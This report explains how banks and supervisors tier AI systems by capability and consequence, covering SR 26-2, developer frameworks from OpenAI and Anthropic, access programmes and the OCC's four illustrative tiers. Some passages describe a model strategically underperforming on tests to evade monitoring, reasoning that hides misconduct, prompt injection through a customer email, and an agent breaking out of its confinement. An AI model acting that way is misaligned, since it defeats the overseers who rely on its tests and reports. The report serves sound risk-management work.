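# Capability Tiers and Containment Controls for Advanced AI in Financial Institutions

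## What banks classify, and the gap in US model guidance

Capability tiers and containment controls are two connected ways to manage the risks of advanced AI. A system's tier determines how much scrutiny and restriction it receives. Containment controls are the technical and organisational limits on its actions and on the effects of its failures. Banks now need both because many of them run software built on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and some of that software can write code, find flaws in other software or start a payment. A model's developer grades it by what it can do, but a bank has to grade the system it has built with the model, including the job that system does.

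### Model, system, agent and use

A hypothetical bank holds suspicious card payments until an analyst has reviewed them. It licenses a general-purpose language model, the base model, from an outside developer. The same model may also serve a law firm or a games studio. The bank connects the model to transaction records and customer files, writes instructions for it, and has it draft a summary of each held payment for the analyst. The base model together with those data, permissions and instructions makes up an AI system. If the bank then adds a tool that lets the system lift holds itself, and lets it choose which records to consult first, the system becomes an agent, because it now plans and takes actions through tools instead of only producing text. The use is the job the system does, here reviewing held card payments under, say, $500. Applying the same agent to corporate wire transfers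 would be a new use, even if the code stayed the same.

The tier applies to a system in a particular use, because the harm depends mostly on what the bank adds to the base model. An analyst may notice the mistake in a misleading summary, but wrongly lifting a fraud hold sends stolen money out of the bank, and wrongly releasing a corporate wire sends out much more. All three uses have the same base model, so a tier based on the model alone would be too strict for the summaries or too lax for the wires. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, makes the same point in a framework it issued to its examiners in November 2026. It says that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model confined to internal drafting. *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*,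 published in The National Law Review, predicts that examiners will look harder at systems that release fraud holds, make payments or decide on credit in real time.

The system a bank classifies also includes its prohibitions. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that may answer account inquiries and schedule appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for claims. If the bank lifts the ban on refunds, it has a different system to classify, even though the base model and the customers are the same.

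The base model still matters because its abilities set an outer limit on what the system could do if the bank's restrictions failed. A weak restriction is riskier when the model is good at finding software flaws.

### Model risk management and the three lines of defence

Banks were checking their software and grading it by use long before agents arrived, under the heading of model risk management. A bank inventories, validates, monitors and governs the models it relies on, which American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* lists as those behind credit underwriting, stress testing, capital calculations and fraud detection. The current US guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which may come from decisions based on a model's output. Validation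 generally comes before first use and has three components: an assessment of whether the design is conceptually sound, a comparison of outputs with what later happened, and continued monitoring as products, clients and markets change. How rigorous all this should be depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure (how large a portfolio or business decision the output affects) with purpose (a model that helps to meet a regulatory requirement generally ranks as riskier than one that does not). The guidance adds that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

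Banks commonly divide this work among three lines of defence. The business that runs a system and benefits from it owns the risk; a separate risk function sets standards and challenges the business's judgement; internal audit checks whether both follow the bank's policies. At the hypothetical bank, the card-payments unit would propose a tier for its hold-release agent, the risk function would test the proposal and might insist on a stricter tier, and auditors would later check whether the agent's releases had stayed within the approved limits. The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies describes something similar without using the phrase "three lines of defence". The agencies call for "effective challenge" by experts with the knowledge to criticise a model, the independence to stay objective and the standing to get things changed. They also ask internal audit to evaluate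 the whole practice without repeating the validation. They do not prescribe an organisation chart, and they hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, however the bank arranges its risk function.

### The replacement of SR 11-7

SR 11-7 was the governing text for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly developed it and issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in June 2017. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, traces the guidance to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when institutions relied on complex risk and valuation models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress, and too few people inside them had the independence to object.

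On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. In its covering notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance and its examiners' handbook on model risk management. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks that have many complex models or activities beyond ordinary community banking.

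The guidance has little legal force. The agencies state that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote says supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. The American Banker piece doubts that calling the document guidance makes much difference in practice. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, had classed SR 11-7 as a rule for the purposes of the Congressional Review Act even though the agencies had issued it as guidance. It also predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and challenge their AI, and reports from later in 2026 bear this out.

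The passage that matters most for agents is in another footnote, where the agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". AI that is neither generative nor agentic stays within scope. The agencies add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool, process or system that the guidance does not cover. The OCC's covering notice repeats the exclusion but omits this statement about controls, so a banker who read only the notice could wrongly conclude that the excluded models need none.

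The boundary of SR 26-2 can fall within a single process. The hypothetical bank uses a statistical score to decide which card payments to hold. That score is a model under SR 26-2, so the guidance on validation and monitoring applies to it. The agent that reads the alert and lifts the hold is outside SR 26-2, so the guidance is less developed for the step at which money leaves the bank.

The American Bankers Association, the industry's trade body, welcomed the change, saying it made room for responsible innovation. The American Banker article partly agrees, because rigidly applying rules for statistical models to language models had created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment, but it objects that the agencies removed a poorly fitting framework without replacing it. That objection was fair for the first six months or so, because banks had a general instruction to govern these systems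 and almost no federal text written specifically for them.

### Why quantitative estimates are the wrong starting point for agents

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". They exclude simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software that applies no such theory. They also exclude generative and agentic AI, and the only reason they give is that it is novel. Even without that exclusion, the definition would have been difficult to apply to these systems.

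A bank can check a credit model by comparing its predicted probabilities of default with the defaults that later occur. The hold-release agent takes a series of steps: it opens a file, reads an email from the customer, concludes that the payment is genuine and lifts the hold. The bank can and should count how many released payments turn out to be fraudulent, but that count will not show whether the agent also opened files it had no need to see, or copied a customer's details into an outgoing message because a fraudster had planted an instruction in the email.

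An agent also selects actions itself. The agencies say model risk may arise from decisions based on a model's output, which leaves a step between the output and the harm where a person or a fixed rule decides what to do. Automated lending had already reduced that step, but the bank still writes the rule that turns a score into an approval.

The carve-out for rule-based software could also exclude the simple transaction agent in the OCC's comparison, which could be riskier than a sophisticated drafting tool. Because that agent may contain no statistical theory, it could fall outside SR 26-2's definition of a model even without the footnote on agentic AI. The definition classifies software by its method, although an agent's danger comes largely from its permissions.

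Validation is a separate problem because it works best on a model that stays the same. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC recognises validation at a single point in time may not be enough where the same input can yield different outputs, or where behaviour changes with a model update, a new prompt or a third party's modification. A bank that licenses its base model may control only some of these factors. SR 26-2 covers vendor models, and in it the agencies concede that a bank may never receive the underlying code, data or methodology. They still consider it sound practice to understand a vendor model's design and development data, which is a demanding expectation for a frontier model.

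The American Banker article also objects that the old guidance governed individual models, each with an owner, a validator and performance thresholds, whereas agents work in networks where one agent's output becomes another's input. This is an accurate description of agents, but the criticism is somewhat harsh because the 2026 text does advise banks to assess aggregate risk, including interactions and dependencies among models. The text is much less helpful in deciding who is responsible for an error that arises between two agents with different owners.

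Much of model risk management still applies to agents. A clear statement of purpose, an inventory, independent challenge, and tighter limits on anything that goes live before validation is complete all make sense for a system that acts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) ("super intelligence" has been the US government's term for AI of any capability level since an executive order of September 2026) reports a similar position at the OCC, under which certain principles of model risk management may be instructive and a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the consequences of failure, the rate of change, the variability of outputs and the reliance on outside models. The problems are mainly in the definition of a model and the testing methods developed around it.

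### The request for information, and what examiners ask meanwhile

In April the OCC said that the agencies planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management, with particular attention to banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request creates no rules, but agencies use the comments to decide whether to act. It was still a plan in June, according to *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report published by CNA. No published version has turned up in coverage through November 2026, but the agencies may have issued one. The Federal Register, where US agencies publish such notices, would show whether they have. In November the FDIC published a separate request about examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats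 grow*. Among other things, the FDIC seeks comment on how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of new technology from properly controlled experiments.

People familiar with the matter told Reuters in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, and to say whether they had "kill switches". *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, shows that by October the questions had turned to AI agents. The three agencies were reportedly asking what limits banks place on agents, who approves their actions, whether the bank can audit their decisions and how it would shut one down. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the agencies confirmed neither. If they are accurate, banks face detailed questions about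 systems for which the model guidance gives them no agreed way to answer. CNA lists model risk management among the existing frameworks on which supervisors were relying, although the agencies had excluded generative and agentic AI from it two months earlier.

### Mythos and the spring meetings

The agencies drew that boundary in the same month that finance ministers began discussing frontier AI capability. Anthropic, a US developer, announced in April 2026 that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every big operating system and web browser. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, with Federal Reserve chair Jay Powell, called in the heads of some of the largest Wall Street banks to discuss it. The following week the model dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, according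 to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Dan Katz, the IMF's deputy head, expected cyber risk to be essential business for months. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, saw no adequate governance framework for such models, while François-Louis Michaud of the European Banking Authority acknowledged that much remained to be done but said that supervisors were "not starting from scratch". Some of the alarm was second-hand, because Anthropic had shared the model with only about 40 companies and many European regulators and executives could not test it. One banking executive said that the matter was obviously serious if the claims were true, but that it was too early to know.

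The officials worried mainly about attackers who might use such a model against banks. A bank that builds on a frontier model brings some of the same ability inside its own systems, under its own permissions. It has to decide how to classify each system, given what the base model can do and what the bank has connected it to, and what limits, testing and human oversight each tier requires. It also has to decide who reviews and documents these decisions, so that others can challenge them and the bank can reopen them when the system changes.

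## How model developers grade dangerous capabilities and restrict access

A developer grades a base model before any bank builds on it. The developer chooses a harm serious enough to plan for and sets a capability threshold, which describes the ability that would make that harm much more likely. It then tests the model for that ability and adds safeguards if the model has it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish schemes of this kind. Their safeguards affect banks directly because they determine who can use a model and for what work.

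### Harms and thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if it can identify a plausible path from the capability to harm on that scale and can measure the capability with tests. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet these criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

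Each area has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, and a model at Critical opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

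Anthropic's two levels concern only chemical and biological weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, sets the lower threshold at significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making or obtaining and then using weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches the higher threshold if it would let a well-funded team take a novel weapon from design to release without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind weapons whose consequences would be at least as severe as those of COVID-19. Its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, label the lower level CB-1 and the higher CB-2.

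These labels have no common scale. "Critical" means little without the area it applies to, and CB-2 has no equivalent in cybersecurity. The definitions also change. Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 to more closely match the threat it was concerned about, so findings of "not CB-2" from April and September may be based on different definitions.

Both companies also limit their commitments on safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. A bank that relies on a developer's safeguards therefore depends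 on a voluntary policy that the developer can rewrite.

### How the tests led to the September determinations

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

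The evidence came from automated tests and expert assessment. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can build exploits from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of this material in training, so it assembled a second set of 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. On this set, Astra got its own code to run far more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In the expert-led work, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

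The expert results are more relevant to the definition of Critical than the perfect ExploitBench score is, because ExploitBench starts from known flaws. Even so, OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so the company had to judge whether the evidence met it. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, company leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

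Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it treats as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities (*System Card*, 2026). The model's results on the relevant tests differed only modestly from those of the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had judged to disqualify Mythos 5.1 from CB-2. Those weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce experts. Anthropic still gave it the expanded biological safeguards used for its Fable models, so a bank cannot infer a model's safeguards from its capability level alone.

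The cyber findings for Opus 5.5 are separate from its CB level and matter more to a bank. The model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card, but Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop novel offensive capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that outside evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release.

Government testers had already provided some outside evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed finance ministers in April. In an evaluation that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran it on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, where taking over a corporate network required 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The results are good evidence that Anthropic's claims had substance,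 but weaker evidence of how the model would perform against a large bank, because the range had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

A test can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in evaluations than in real use, as a research concern, and proposes using a cautious upper estimate of capability where it cannot rule this out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could strategically underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI has not shown that Astra does this unprompted, but a finding that a model falls below a threshold deserves somewhat less confidence than a finding that it has crossed one.

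### OpenAI's framework since the summer

OpenAI has changed its practice since the summer of 2026 but does not appear to have replaced its framework. The latest published version found for this report is version 2, from April 2025, and OpenAI used that version's two cyber tests when it designated Astra. A newer version may exist, so a bank should check OpenAI's site before citing version 2.

OpenAI has announced a revision of its Preparedness Framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, said that the company needed an approach that went beyond the current framework and that it would "evolve" the text. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described the rewrite as already under way. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the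 company was working on a framework to codify its new practices, including safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a training run is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before it is released to customers. A separate governance document that OpenAI (2026) published in May explains how its practices fit California and EU law, and leaves the Preparedness Framework in place as the foundation.

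This matters because version 2 is least detailed at the level Astra has reached. For a model at Critical in cybersecurity, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some of the work, strengthened its controls and then judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It explained the safeguards in a series of informative posts, but it is harder to hold a company to posts than to a numbered policy.

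*Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, reports a more ambitious proposal made at the start of December. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and want each developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass a set limit. They favour basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next stretch of text, together with other evaluations. Common limits would make it easier for a bank to compare suppliers. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal does not settle who would enforce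 the limits.

### How thresholds become access rules

When a model reaches a threshold, the first duties fall on its developer. At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model, and at Critical it must also have them during development. For Astra this meant isolated test environments, restrictions on network and tool access, and automated monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions. Monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the workloads it covers. Customers notice the safeguards when the developer decides who may use the model's most dangerous abilities.

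In 2026, Anthropic at first restricted access to the whole Mythos Preview model. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the named launch partners, most of which were technology companies. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley reportedly began testing the model within days. Only about 40 companies had access by then, so nearly every bank in the world had to defend itself against a capability it could not try on its own systems.

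By September Anthropic was offering one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They have the same underlying abilities but different safeguards, and only vetted users can work with Mythos 5.1 directly. A bank that had access to Mythos Preview in April may not have access to Mythos 5.1 now, because each model and each form has its own conditions.

Anthropic restricts Opus 5.5 mainly by task. Anthropic and the large cloud providers sell the model generally, even though it matches or beats Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's reported cyber tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic plans to widen access for security professionals who pass its Cyber Verification Program. Most banks can therefore buy a model with roughly the cyber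 ability that Anthropic restricted in the spring, but they cannot ordinarily use that ability.

OpenAI similarly restricts access to Astra. Its Daybreak programme gives selected organisations earlier or wider access than ordinary customers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra would go first to organisations in Daybreak Access, and in the following days to paying ChatGPT users and to developers who build on OpenAI's models. The most advanced cyber functions went to a small group of testers, and OpenAI planned to extend them to defenders through a further tier, Daybreak Blue.

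OpenAI accepts that these limits will also block some legitimate work by businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic has likewise chosen a wider safety margin for Opus 5.5 while it works to reduce false alarms. A bank's security team may find that a model refuses the work they bought it for, or silently passes it to a weaker model.

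### What a bank can infer from a threshold

A developer's thresholds are of little use for judging the errors that a bank meets every day. The agent described earlier, which lifts holds on card payments under $500, would have to release about 200 million fraudulent payments to lose $100 billion, and OpenAI's bar for severe harm is higher still. Wrongly releasing one payment is plausible and easy to measure, but it is not severe on OpenAI's scale, and it is not new, since banks were releasing fraudulent payments well before 2021. A misquoted fee falls even further short, because the bank can refund it. OpenAI says that it addresses less severe harms by other means, but its High and Critical levels do not measure them.

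A model with a higher capability rating can still be more dependable. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High in cybersecurity and Astra at Critical, but reports that Astra is significantly better at resisting prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads) and significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in simulated workplaces. If the hypothetical bank chose between them by threshold alone, it would prefer Sol for the hold-release agent, although the evidence most relevant to that job favours Astra. Cases like this are part of the dispute over whether to tier models by capability or by consequence.

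That evidence comes from the developer's own tests and compares one model with another, so the bank cannot learn from it how often Astra would wrongly release a payment when connected to the bank's own records. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misconduct, which is a drawback for a bank that planned to rely on reading that reasoning.

The cyber level is most useful for judging how the bank's own restrictions might fail. If the hold-release agent runs on Astra and can execute code, the bank should assume that the base model might find an unknown flaw in the software meant to confine it, and should plan the agent's isolation accordingly. The CB levels are much less useful here. CB-1 status means that the supplier has biological safeguards in place, which may occasionally block a legitimate query, such as one from an analyst covering pharmaceutical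 companies. It does not indicate whether the model can read a customer's email correctly.

Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to act independently and conceal what they do. A bank's payments agent could resemble this description. However, the threshold concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, and Anthropic expects it to apply first inside AI companies. A finding of low risk, such as Anthropic's for Opus 5.5, is reassuring about catastrophe, but the bank still has to assess the risk of ordinary operational losses.

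### What belongs in the bank's own file

Developers' grades are still worth recording if the bank notes exactly which product they describe, starting with the model version. "Claude" or "GPT-6" is too vague, and even the exact version requested may not be the one that answers. If a bank asks Opus 5.5 to check code for vulnerabilities, Opus 4.8 may answer instead, so the file should note any rerouting the supplier discloses.

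The safeguard variant needs its own entry because two customers of the same model can get different behaviour. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the obvious example, but smaller differences also matter. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. Anthropic's "preserved thinking", a safeguard that stops customers from editing the model's earlier context, applies to Opus 5.5 only on developer accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. The variant also determines which published results apply. OpenAI's charts of Astra's cyber performance show the model with Daybreak Blue access, not in its normal production setting, so a bank with a standard account should not assume its staff can get the same results.

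The bank should record the area, level and date of each threshold status, along with the version of the developer's policy, and keep the developer's wording. OpenAI "could not rule out" Critical for Astra in August and concluded in September that the model met it; Anthropic "treats" Opus 5.5 as CB-1. A single yes-or-no box would lose the different degrees of certainty in these phrases.

The entry should end with the terms of use, including which legal entity and which staff have access, for what purposes, and whether access depends on a vetting programme that the supplier could change or end. A bank admitted to a programme for defensive security work should not assume that it may use the same model in customer operations. The file should also note when the supplier can interrupt the service. If OpenAI's monitor flags an Astra task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may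 be able to review the action, but a flagged task running through the developer interface stops. OpenAI warns that this can happen to long-running agents and to legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity. The hold-release agent, for example, could stop after lifting a hold but before recording why.

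## How financial supervisors sort AI systems into tiers

Bank supervisors mostly grade an AI model, or the job a bank has given it, by the harm a failure could cause, whereas developers grade a base model by what it can do. One US scheme grades the whole institution. Mayer Brown describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to release a framework specifically for AI. The agency announced the framework, with four illustrative tiers, on 4 November 2026 in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026).

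### A resource for examiners

The OCC wrote the framework for its own examiners, who inspect national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. They may use it to decide what to ask about AI and how closely to look. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), the framework creates no new legal requirements or supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess their own AI with it. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. The risk that an agent loses customers' money, for example, is an operational risk. A bank also does not need a separate AI risk appetite (a statement of how much risk its board will accept).

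Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, says in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For Bank Use Of "Super Intelligence"* that the framework fills, in certain respects, the gap left by April's model risk guidance, which excluded generative and agentic AI. It does, but with topics for examiners, so a bank still has no standard it can show it has met. The framework applies only to institutions the OCC supervises. State examiners have a different document, which the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released in September. The OCC framework has no size threshold, whereas the April guidance is aimed mainly at larger banks. Sheppard's *OCC Issues Examiner Framework For Banks' Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that examiners should adjust their review of a community bank to its size, complexity and risk, and to what its AI does and how independently it acts.

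The OCC uses permissive verbs almost throughout its guidance. Its central principle is that the intensity of a bank's controls "could increase" with the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. Some law firms' summaries are stricter. Arnold & Porter writes that banks "should" increase their controls, and Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes proportional controls as an instruction. A compliance officer relying on these summaries could easily tell the board that the OCC requires something it only suggests.

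The difference matters most when an examiner finds a weakness. Examiners can record a serious one as a matter requiring attention (MRA), a formal criticism that the bank has to address. Under standards that took effect at the OCC and the FDIC on 2 November 2026, an MRA requires either a violation of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk. Crowell & Moring concludes that departing from the framework is not enough by itself. If the hypothetical bank had never assigned a tier to the agent that lifts holds on card payments, an examiner could ask why but could not issue an MRA for the missing tier alone. If the agent's releases exposed the bank to material losses, the examiner might have grounds for an MRA even if no loss had yet occurred and the bank had filled in every tiering form.

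Banks will probably use the framework anyway. Jones Day expects examiners to refer to it in upcoming examinations, and The National Law Review advises banks to pay close attention to it when designing their compliance programmes. Banks should note the date of the version they use, because the OCC intends to update the framework regularly. The agency also discloses that it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

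### The factors the OCC weighs

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Tiering belongs to the risk pillar, where the examiner considers what would happen if a system's output or action were unfit for its purpose. A bank may classify each use before deployment and again after a material change.

Morrison Foerster lists nine factors that could be relevant. Several concern the harm: the consequence of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and the impact on customers and on the bank's finances. If the hold-release agent makes a wrong decision, stolen money leaves the bank, and the bank may not get it back. Autonomy and the scope of the system's permissions show how much the bank has delegated. Interdependencies are the links to other systems, through which one error can spread. Data sensitivity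 matters even when an agent moves no money, since a fraud file contains a lot of information about a customer.

The remaining two factors are provenance and explainability. Provenance includes whether the bank built the model or relies on a third party. Explainability is the ability to trace an output to a rationale, which can also be a legal matter in lending. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives the example of adverse action notices, in which a lender tells an applicant why it refused credit. If nobody can reconstruct why a system refused an applicant, that is a problem even if the system's decisions are statistically sound.

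The National Law Review says that no mandatory formula turns these factors into a tier, while Legal 500 says that the OCC's method "scores" each use case on several factors. Both descriptions can be right if an examiner rates the factors one by one and then forms an overall judgement. However, two careful people could reasonably put the same system in different tiers if, for example, an action is irreversible but every other factor looks mild.

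Human oversight complicates the classification further. The OCC says that a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" to the system and the degree of human oversight. The first two describe the danger, but oversight is a control against it. A bank can therefore lower a system's tier by adding a reviewer, and the lower tier may justify lighter controls elsewhere. This is reasonable if the reviewer catches errors, but adding a reviewer who approves everything lowers the tier without reducing the risk. As a simple precaution, the bank can record the system's tier both with and without the reviewer.

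### The four illustrative tiers

Tier 1 is the OCC's highest-risk tier. The profiles depend partly on two forms of oversight. With a human-in-the-loop, a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human-on-the-loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. The table follows Crowell & Moring's summary.

| OCC tier | Illustrative profile | Illustrative uses |
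|---|---|---|
| Tier 4: Low (lowest-risk) | No direct action; no exposure to customer or financial data; full human control | Internal productivity tools; code assistance; general questions from staff |
| Tier 3: Moderate | Support for decisions, with a mandatory human-in-the-loop; limited data sensitivity; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; research with an agent's help |
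| Tier 2: High | Direct action, or support that carries great weight in a decision; human-on-the-loop; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; customer messages that an agent initiates; handling of anti-money-laundering alerts; code assistance for changes to internal code or data access |
| Tier 1: Critical (highest-risk) | Direct action with full or partial autonomy; little or no reversibility; high financial or customer impact | Autonomous payments; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds; market access |

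Lending appears in both of the upper tiers. An AI system that helps an underwriter is in Tier 2, and one that makes the credit decision in real time is in Tier 1. The applicant, the loan and possibly the base model are the same in both cases, but the bank delegates more to the Tier 1 system.

Coding tools span an even wider range of tiers. A tool that suggests code to a programmer is in Tier 4, while one that helps change internal code or access to data is in Tier 2. Crowell & Moring advises banks to classify these tools by their permissions and possible effect on live systems, not by product name. A bank that bought one coding assistant for all its staff may therefore need several entries for it in its inventory. In May 2026, New York's Department of Financial Services noted that secure programming may include extra testing and human oversight of AI-generated code before it goes live.

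Tier 1 seems the better fit for the hypothetical bank's agent unless the bank caps the total that the agent can release. The OCC lists fraud-hold release among its Tier 1 uses. Its examples are not mandatory classifications, so the bank could argue that no single release has a high impact because the agent handles only payments under $500. But the agent works quickly, and 1,000 wrong releases could cost close to $500,000. Arnold & Porter reports that the OCC also warns about high-speed agent activity, which could affect fraud losses, liquidity and the availability of services.

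The tool that only drafts summaries of held payments is harder to place. An analyst reviews each summary before deciding, as in Tier 3, but the tool reads customer records, which do not fit that tier's "limited data sensitivity". If analysts follow the summary nearly every time, it also strongly influences the decision, which is part of the Tier 2 profile. Each published profile combines several traits, so a system may match traits from two tiers. The bank should then choose the higher-risk tier or record why it did not.

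The OCC treats a much wider range of errors as consequential than model developers do. A chatbot's misquoted fee falls far below any developer's threshold, but the OCC places customer messages that an agent initiates in Tier 2. According to Legal 500, the agency specifically mentions invented statements about fees, rates, account status and policies, and such errors may increase a bank's exposure to claims of unfair or deceptive practices. A bank can easily refund one customer, but if its chatbot has given thousands of people the wrong rate, the bank has to find them all and work out what it owes each of them.

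Higher-risk uses may call for less autonomy, closer human review, harder testing and better recovery plans, The National Law Review reports, but the OCC does not assign any of these controls to a particular tier. One bank could put its hold-release agent in Tier 1 and require a person to approve every release, while another could use the same tier and rely on a low payment limit and a rapid shutdown. This flexibility suits an agency that supervises both very large and very small banks, but directors and examiners cannot tell from the tier alone what restrains an agent, which makes tiers a poor basis for comparing banks.

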